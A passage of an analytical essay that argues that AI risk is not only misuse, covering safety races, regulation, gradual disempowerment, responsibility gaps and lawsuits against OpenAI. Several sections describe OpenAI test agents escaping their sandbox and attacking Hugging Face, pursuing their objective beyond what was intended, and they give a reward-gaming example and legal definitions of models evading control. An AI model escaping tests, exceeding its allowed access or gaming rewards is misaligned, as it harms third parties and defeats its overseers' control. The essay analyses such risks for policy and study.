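Zuckerberg's explanation is that safety is profitable. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his view that people won't want agents that depart from their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. If he is right, the profits in the table are wrong, because a company that cuts testing will lose customers. Suppose cutting testing earns a company only 45, not 75, when its rival tests fully. The company then does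 better by testing fully too, which earns it 49. But if the rival cuts testing, the company still earns 40 by cutting and only 15 by testing. Two companies will therefore both test if they trust each other to, but may both cut testing if they don't, so they could still gain from coordinating even in this more hopeful version.

Customers can also switch to another company's agent if theirs keeps ignoring instructions, but nobody can tell from ordinary use whether an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Liability helps only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful.

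### Whether markets and regulators can end the race

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case against the worry about races in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that competition can make companies less safe, as it has in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries, among others. In their view, these races happened because companies could leave other people to bear the costs of poor safety, and because customers and workers could not easily tell how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulators forced companies to bear those costs through measures such as inspections and liability.

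Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, leads the industry in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety helped to cause commercial success, with some help from regulators who could revoke licences. They expect AI races to differ between industries, and want governments to regulate each industry separately.

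This is good evidence that competition doesn't always reward recklessness. In the two-company example, regulators can impose the fine, and customers can impose part of it. But four companies are a small sample, and Uber lost its self-driving business only after its car had killed someone. Many of the older races also ended only after people had died. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, and stricter fire-safety laws followed. Corrections that come only after an accident would be much less reassuring if the first accident were very large.

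Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has gone differently from self-driving cars. It is usually easy to link a crash to a faulty car, but hard to show that an app harmed a particular teenager, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Regulators were slow to act. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about its platforms' potential harm to children and teenagers. The settlement supports Zuckerberg's point that companies face liability, but it came after Meta had run those platforms for many years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

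Narayanan and Kapoor are also less worried about competition to develop new AI methods than about competition to put AI to use. This was a reasonable emphasis in 2025, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before they had any customers. Hugging Face suffered part of the harm from OpenAI's poor precautions, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor say causes races to the bottom. Regulating one industry at a time would not obviously help, since the test was part of AI development and not of any industry that uses AI.

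Governments intervened in AI development in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. A government that can delay a release could in principle also require more testing. But these interventions came after the companies had built the models, and a model can do harm during testing, even if it is never released.

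In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against broad restrictions on what companies may release. They would rather governments invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems. Resilience protects people from accidents as well as from malicious users. But they concede that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, because building resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate. Their remedies for a race therefore depend on policymaking that, by their own account, the United States does badly.

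Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents, races and misuse as separate risks. Even if their remedies worked perfectly, the claim that misuse accounts for all AI risk would be false unless the remaining risk of accidents was negligible. Nobody would need to inspect a car company's factories or revoke its licence if the only danger came from customers who meant harm.

### Competition between states

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race each other to neglect AI safety. A government has little to gain from letting companies use unsafe AI, because most of the resulting accidents will happen in its own country. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, and fear of local accidents turned many people against nuclear power.

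The comparison works well for an unsafe medical program in a local hospital, but less well for an agent connected to the internet, which can do damage abroad as easily as at home. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, mentions Australian government websites. Narayanan and Kapoor also deliberately leave out military AI, where the pressure on governments is likely to be greatest.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, as saying that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. If leaders in China or Russia reason in the same way, each country may expect the others to build these weapons and so build them itself, even though it considers them unsafe. Speed also leaves people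 less time to correct small failures, which is one of the conditions for what Perrow calls normal accidents.

No authority above the great powers can fine them for cutting their testing, so they would have to make an agreement and verify it themselves. DigiconAsia reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared a pause in AI development to arms control. A pause would require major developers in several countries to follow common rules, and well-meant restraint by the United States or China could break down if either feared falling behind. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers already worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

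Krueger, who prefers to call most AI risk structural rather than divide it into accidents and misuse, is more hopeful. In testimony recorded by openParliament, he told Canadian legislators that companies race partly because they want to make a lot of money and partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will". He thinks the companies are wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race, because developers need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of energy, and governments could restrict access to both.

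This kind of cooperation has precedents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, and computer chips have far more legitimate uses than missile interceptors do. An AI treaty looks possible but difficult, and until there is one, governments will have reasons to take risks that none of them wants.

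### Losing influence gradually

Competition might also do serious harm without a war or a single large accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work people do in each. They think this could eventually become an existential catastrophe even if AI only improved step by step and no AI system was openly hostile.

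Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a country gets 60% of its tax revenue from wages. A general strike would threaten most of the government's income, so the government has to listen to the strikers. If AI later does most of the work and wages supply only 5% of the revenue, the government can ignore them. Citizens may still have the vote, but they have lost one way to make politicians respect it.

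Competition explains why people might let AI displace them. An accounting firm that replaces its clerks with cheaper AI can lower its prices, so its rivals have to do the same or lose clients. A government that protected clerks' jobs might see its companies lose business to foreign ones. Losses in one area can also make losses in another harder to resist. For example, people with less money have less political influence, and so less chance of passing a law to protect their incomes.

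Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone intending it. In the coups described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, by contrast, a small group sets out to take power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their causes, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In the scenario it describes, people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford what they need to survive. Some people might deliberately use the situation to grab power, and that part of the harm would be misuse.

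*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment would leave fewer customers to pay for AI and might lead voters to demand restrictions while their votes still counted. A financial crisis or a war could also interrupt the investment that AI companies depend on.

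Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI might replace most workers without a sudden leap in its abilities, and that slow losses may not provoke much resistance. A clerk who loses her job this year may blame her employer rather than the whole economy. But their scenario depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most human work, and on enough voters and governments doing little about it for years. The best time to stop the process would be early, when people still had most of their influence but had less evidence that they were losing it.

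So far there is little sign of such a loss in the job market. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay discusses the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures are about what one would expect whether the process is at an early stage or never happens. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence against the misuse-only claim than accidents that competition has already helped to cause, such as the Uber crash.

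## Whether human fault makes every case misuse

Human fault does not make every case misuse, because misuse requires an intention to do harm and fault includes carelessness. Almost any harm that AI does involves somebody who built the system, released it or failed to watch it, and often that person was at fault. Uber's engineers switched off the braking system that could have saved a pedestrian, and OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. A defender of the misuse-only claim can cite such faults to argue that accidents and runaway agents are not exceptions, but that argument counts carelessness as misuse.

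### Blaming the people behind the machine

Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* appeared in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hiltzik thinks the systems that supposedly ran wild that summer were still under their handlers' control, but that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own," he writes. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards before the attack on Hugging Face, and other companies seem to have left their systems running unattended. Hiltzik also holds people responsible for bombing the school in Minab after relying on AI.

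Hiltzik applies his rule to AI's successes as well. When Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, a biologist in Copenhagen objected that his team had already found the pattern and revealed it to Claude while using the model as a tool. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system and that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Whoever is right, Hiltzik is at least consistent, since he holds people responsible for AI's successes as well as its failures.

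He also quotes a post about the OpenAI incident by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell objects to the story of rogue agents that escape from their cages and scheme together as a swarm. In her view, "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions."

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is more specific about what those humans did. She told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that AI companies build models with these abilities on purpose, and that OpenAI then gave the models an ambiguous goal and the tools for a cyberattack, and did not monitor them. Her employer, the AI policy research group AI Now Institute, presents an interview in *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* in which she says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the whole incident.

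These critics make a good case against OpenAI, but Hiltzik goes too far when he says the systems were still under control. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into its own network until days after the agents attacked Hugging Face. A driver who falls asleep could regain control by waking up, but he isn't controlling the car while he sleeps. Hiltzik's other remark, that people can control AI systems if they bother to, is more plausible, and it implies that people sometimes don't control them.

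Khlaaf adds that the models were only pursuing an objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue. But training can produce behaviour the trainers never wanted, as when a company rewards an agent for closing complaints and the agent learns to send useless replies. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor whom Bode quotes in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, also rejects the phrase "rogue AI". He says the models had no agenda of their own, but he grants that they pursued their objective further than intended. That makes the attack unintended, and none of these critics accuses OpenAI of having wanted it.

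### Who benefits from talk of rogue machines

Some critics also object to the language people use about AI. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for telling the story of the Hugging Face attack as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations". Patel wrote of agents that felt frustration, formed a conspiracy and sacrificed themselves for the group, and he compared one of them to Philip II of Macedon. Olson finds no evidence that the agents felt anything. She thinks such writing makes it easy to forget that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards and failed to act on warning signs. She also dislikes calling AI companies "labs", because the word hides that they are businesses trying to raise billions of dollars.

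Patel had already answered such criticism. He saw no value in avoiding words like "motivation" when a behaviour is hard to understand without them.

*'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that such language is convenient for the companies, because people who think of agents as autonomous will hold the builders less responsible. Ahmed borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a shell game in which the designer, the company that deployed the system, its business client or the end user might be responsible, and everyone can say that nobody knows yet. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* similarly suspects OpenAI of wanting people to see the intrusions as an inevitable result of more powerful AI. If they were inevitable, OpenAI's own decisions would matter less.

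Wording probably affects whom people blame. "Agents escape from test" and "OpenAI loses control of its software" could be headlines about the same event, but only the second names a company that could be fined. The wording doesn't change how dangerous the agents are. Olson points out that a scientist could describe a viral infection in Patel's style, although viruses feel nothing. But a virus can also escape from a laboratory and kill people even if nobody there meant any harm. Olson doesn't deny this kind of danger, writing that "the danger is real, but the failures were human."

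The misuse-only claim can protect companies, much as talk of rogue machines can. If all serious danger came from malicious users, a developer would owe the public little more than careful screening of its customers, and could blame a customer whenever something went wrong. Anyone who dislikes talk of rogue machines because it excuses developers has the same reason to be suspicious of the misuse-only claim.

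### The Argument from Human Frailty

The full version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from the press is about existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is some human frailty.
2. If so, we can reduce the existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore we can reduce the existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
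4. We have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend heavily on scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over.
6. Therefore there is little need to spend heavily on such scenarios.

Steps 3 and 6 follow from the others, so the argument depends on premises 1, 2, 4 and 5. Premise 4 is easy to accept, since forgetfulness, overconfidence and malice cause harm in every part of life. Swoboda and colleagues have more doubts about premises 1 and 5.

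One objection to premise 5 is that we could work on human frailties and takeover scenarios at the same time. We may have to study the scenarios to find out which frailties matter. For instance, only an investigation of how agents behaved showed that leaving unsolvable exercises in a hacking test was a dangerous oversight.

Some simple arithmetic gives another reason to doubt premise 5. If premise 1 is true, then:

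P(disaster) = P(frailty) × P(disaster, given frailty)

Suppose there is a 90% chance that people will make a relevant mistake over some period, and a 10% chance that such a mistake leads to disaster. The risk of disaster is then 9%. If better training and management reduce the chance of a mistake to 80%, the risk falls only to 8%. If researchers instead halve the chance that a mistake leads to disaster, the risk falls to 4.5%. People will probably keep making mistakes, so it makes sense to study what happens after they do, including the takeover scenarios.

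According to Premise 1, a disaster needs some human frailty. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers working independently whose separate actions show no particular frailty but whose results are dangerous in combination. One team might publish a method that makes agents more persistent while another publishes one that lets agents share what they have learned. Each team might have tested its own method carefully. AI systems may also do some of the research, in which case not every bad decision would come directly from a person.

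A defender can answer that these people were still at fault because they should have talked to each other, thought harder before combining the two methods, or supervised the AI more closely. Swoboda and colleagues see merit in this answer but think it makes the argument trivial, because one can trace the harm done by any technology to a human shortcoming in the same way.

The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows why. In 1940, four months after it opened, the bridge twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had not understood what wind could do to such a light, flexible deck. Limited knowledge is one of the frailties that Swoboda and colleagues list, so human frailty was necessary for the collapse. It is also necessary whenever somebody falls off a badly made ladder. But knowing this would not help an engineer decide whether to stiffen the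 deck or judge whether bridges are more dangerous than ladders.

Suppose investigators examine 100 AI disasters and find no malicious user behind 60 of them. The claim that all AI risk comes from misuse by users would then be false. The claim that a human was at fault somewhere would still be true, as it would be if the number were 0 or 100, because people built all the systems involved. Since that claim fits every possible result, it can't help a government decide whether to spend money on screening users or on testing systems.

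A defender could make the argument informative again by counting only malice as the relevant human fault. But the argument would then not cover Minab or the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody has shown that malice was behind the harm in either case. It can cover them only by counting other faults too, which means giving up the claim that users intend the harm.

Swoboda and colleagues have two more objections. First, if superintelligent AI is an existential danger, people may get only one chance to deal with it. Engineers learned from the collapse of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge and opened a much stiffer one in 1950, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Second, people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. Leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that some of the best-informed people must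 be badly wrong.

Even so, Swoboda and colleagues think the argument contains an important truth, that more careful people would reduce many serious risks from AI. This is a good reason to regulate developers and train operators.

### Blame, causes and prevention

"It was the humans' fault" can answer three different questions: who is to blame, what caused the harm, and what would prevent it next time. Suppose a landlord knows that his building's boiler is unsafe but does nothing, and it explodes when a tenant turns on the heating. The landlord is entirely to blame, but the causes also include a corroded valve and the tenant's turning on the heating. An inspector or a better valve could have prevented the explosion. Yet the tenant did not misuse the boiler, and the landlord did not want it to explode.

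An AI developer can be in the landlord's position. A company might sell an agent for organising files and hide test results showing that the agent sometimes deletes them. A dentist asks the agent to tidy her records, and it deletes ten years of them. The company is wholly to blame, but the dentist meant no harm and the company only wanted to make a sale. The harm is as clearly unintended as it would be if nobody had done anything wrong.

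Blaming the developer and blaming the user's intentions are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Developer at fault | Developer not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A user intends harm** | A swindler uses a model whose developer has ignored repeated reports of fraud | A swindler deceives a developer that screens its customers carefully |
| **No user intends harm** | An agent deletes a dentist's records after its developer hid the test results | An agent fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed |

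According to the misuse-only view, all the serious risks come from users who want the harm. Hiltzik, Mitchell and Khlaaf argue that humans were at fault for the attack on Hugging Face. They may well be right, but OpenAI's staff were the users and did not want the attack, so it was not misuse in this sense.

People can call the developer's carelessness a kind of misuse, but they would then be defending a different claim from the one that misuse by users accounts for all AI risk. That holds even if the developers knew about the risk and took it anyway, as Krueger expects some to do. A government that accepted the wider definition could not rely on screening for malicious users, because many of the people it counted as misusers would be well-meaning engineers in a hurry.

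The system's own behaviour can be a cause even when a human was also at fault. Suppose an agent under test has a 10% chance of finding a way onto the internet, and a 20% chance of attacking somebody if it does. The chance of an attack is then 2%. If the developer halves the chance of escape by making the test more secure, the risk falls to 1%. Training agents to be half as likely to attack has the same effect, and doing both lowers the risk to 0.5%. The risk depends on both the test's security and the agent's behaviour, and screening users for malice changes neither.

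Sometimes the person best placed to prevent harm isn't the person to blame for it. A hospital can protect itself against a careless software company by keeping good backups, and Hugging Face could fix weaknesses in its systems even though it hadn't caused the attack.

### Harm for which nobody may be to blame

The human-fault reply assumes that somebody is always responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In his view, we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person can know how it will behave and has enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, or else the person who ignores the maker's instructions does. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote and that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. If it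 then does harm, Matthias argued, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. If a human pilot did this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the weapon could make such choices. The more independent it is, the less fair it is to blame them for what it does, just as we stop blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
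- **The commander** ordered the weapon into battle but did not choose the target, and perhaps could not have foreseen the choice.
- **The machine** made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so there seems to be no way to punish it.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

One reply is that the commander is responsible because he sent out a weapon he knew he could not predict. We judge people this way in ordinary life. If a man keeps a tiger in his garden and it mauls a neighbour, the tiger's unpredictability does not excuse him, because it was the reason not to keep one.

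Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no such gap exists. He thinks holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes much more than punishment. We also express disapproval, ask people to explain themselves, demand that they put things right and expect them to change. In his view, we can extend these responses to new technology, as we have before, and may even direct some at the machines.

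The reply about the tiger works well for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had seen warning signs and could have stopped the test. It is weaker when a developer tested a system carefully, had good evidence that it was safe and released it for a good purpose. The developer still took a risk, but so does every company that sells a medicine, and we don't always blame the company for a side effect that no trial could have detected. Tigard is right that we could still ask such a developer to explain what happened and compensate the victims, but people can owe an explanation or even money for something that was not their fault. His argument shows that someone can nearly always answer for a harm, but Hiltzik's view also requires that someone was at fault.

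Neither answer supports the claim that all AI risk is misuse. If Matthias and Sparrow are right, some harms are nobody's fault. If their critics are right, somebody is responsible in every case, but often for taking a risk rather than for trying to hurt anyone.

### The misuse defence in the Raine case

Courts now have to decide who is responsible for some harms involving AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied the allegations. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that the harm resulted at least in part from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

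The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI said Adam had broken its terms of use, disguised his intentions and worked around its safety filters. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Adam's family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

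"Misuse" is broader here than in Anderljung and Hazell's definition, which requires an intention to achieve a harmful outcome. Someone who stands on the top of a stepladder to change a light bulb is misusing the ladder in the legal sense, though he intends no harm. OpenAI's list is just as broad, since a person with good intentions could use a chatbot in an unintended or unforeseeable way. So even if OpenAI wins on this point, the judgment need not mean that a user intended harm.

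The case could also be called misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense, because suicide is deliberate. But Adam's parents say that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. If that is true, it may have helped to form or strengthen his intention, as Latour thinks a gun can do. Screening customers for malice would not have been aimed at finding a teenager in distress.

California law also limits when misuse excuses a manufacturer. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse clears the manufacturer of a defective product only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it counts as the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise the jury can divide the responsibility. If a man was hurt on a ladder that had weak steps, but he was also standing where he shouldn't have been, a jury might find the manufacturer 70% responsible and him 30%,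 and he would receive 70% of his losses. The law can therefore hold both a developer and a user responsible for the same harm.

These rules apply to products, however, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes this as a central dispute in 33 coordinated lawsuits. The families reply that ChatGPT's design was defective because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

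The Raine case had become part of this group in February 2026, when an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined it with eleven others. OpenAI supported combining them, although Adam's parents objected. The judge also halted the cases until another judge could take charge of them all. In the petition that led to the order, lawyers for other families argued that users became psychologically dependent on the chatbot because of features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant availability.

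According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), the families were still finding out at the beginning of December whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Their allegations may be wrong, and a lawsuit includes only some of the conversations. But in their account, much of the danger came from how OpenAI designed its chatbot, not from anyone who wanted to use it as a weapon.

OpenAI faces a different kind of case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. According to Hindustan Times, the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack and failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. If he used it to prepare the shooting, that was misuse. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing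 in part that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The court could accept that the gunman meant to kill and still reject this argument, since a developer can be at fault for making misuse too easy.

State governments have also sued over the design of ChatGPT. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each accused OpenAI of marketing the chatbot as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk. These suits can succeed without proof that a user was malicious.

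### Laws about harm without human direction

Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for AI systems that act without a person directing them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

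- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Help with weapons will normally involve a person who means harm. An unsupervised attack may or may not, because either a criminal or an honest company could start an agent and leave it running. A model that evades its user's control can do harm that the user never wanted. California's lawmakers also avoided the question of whether a machine can have motives. A prosecutor has to show what a murderer intended, but the law on AI requires only that the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done the same thing.

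New York's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the definition of catastrophic risk, so it also covers models that act without meaningful supervision or evade control.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and gives misalignment with human intent as one possible source.

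Lawmakers can be wrong about which dangers are serious, and they wrote these texts partly in response to warnings from the same researchers whose predictions Hiltzik distrusts. So the texts are not independent evidence that a model will ever kill 50 people on its own. Like Hiltzik, the lawmakers hold humans responsible for what AI systems do. But under these texts, a developer that has screened every customer for bad intentions must still assess what its model might do when no one is directing it.
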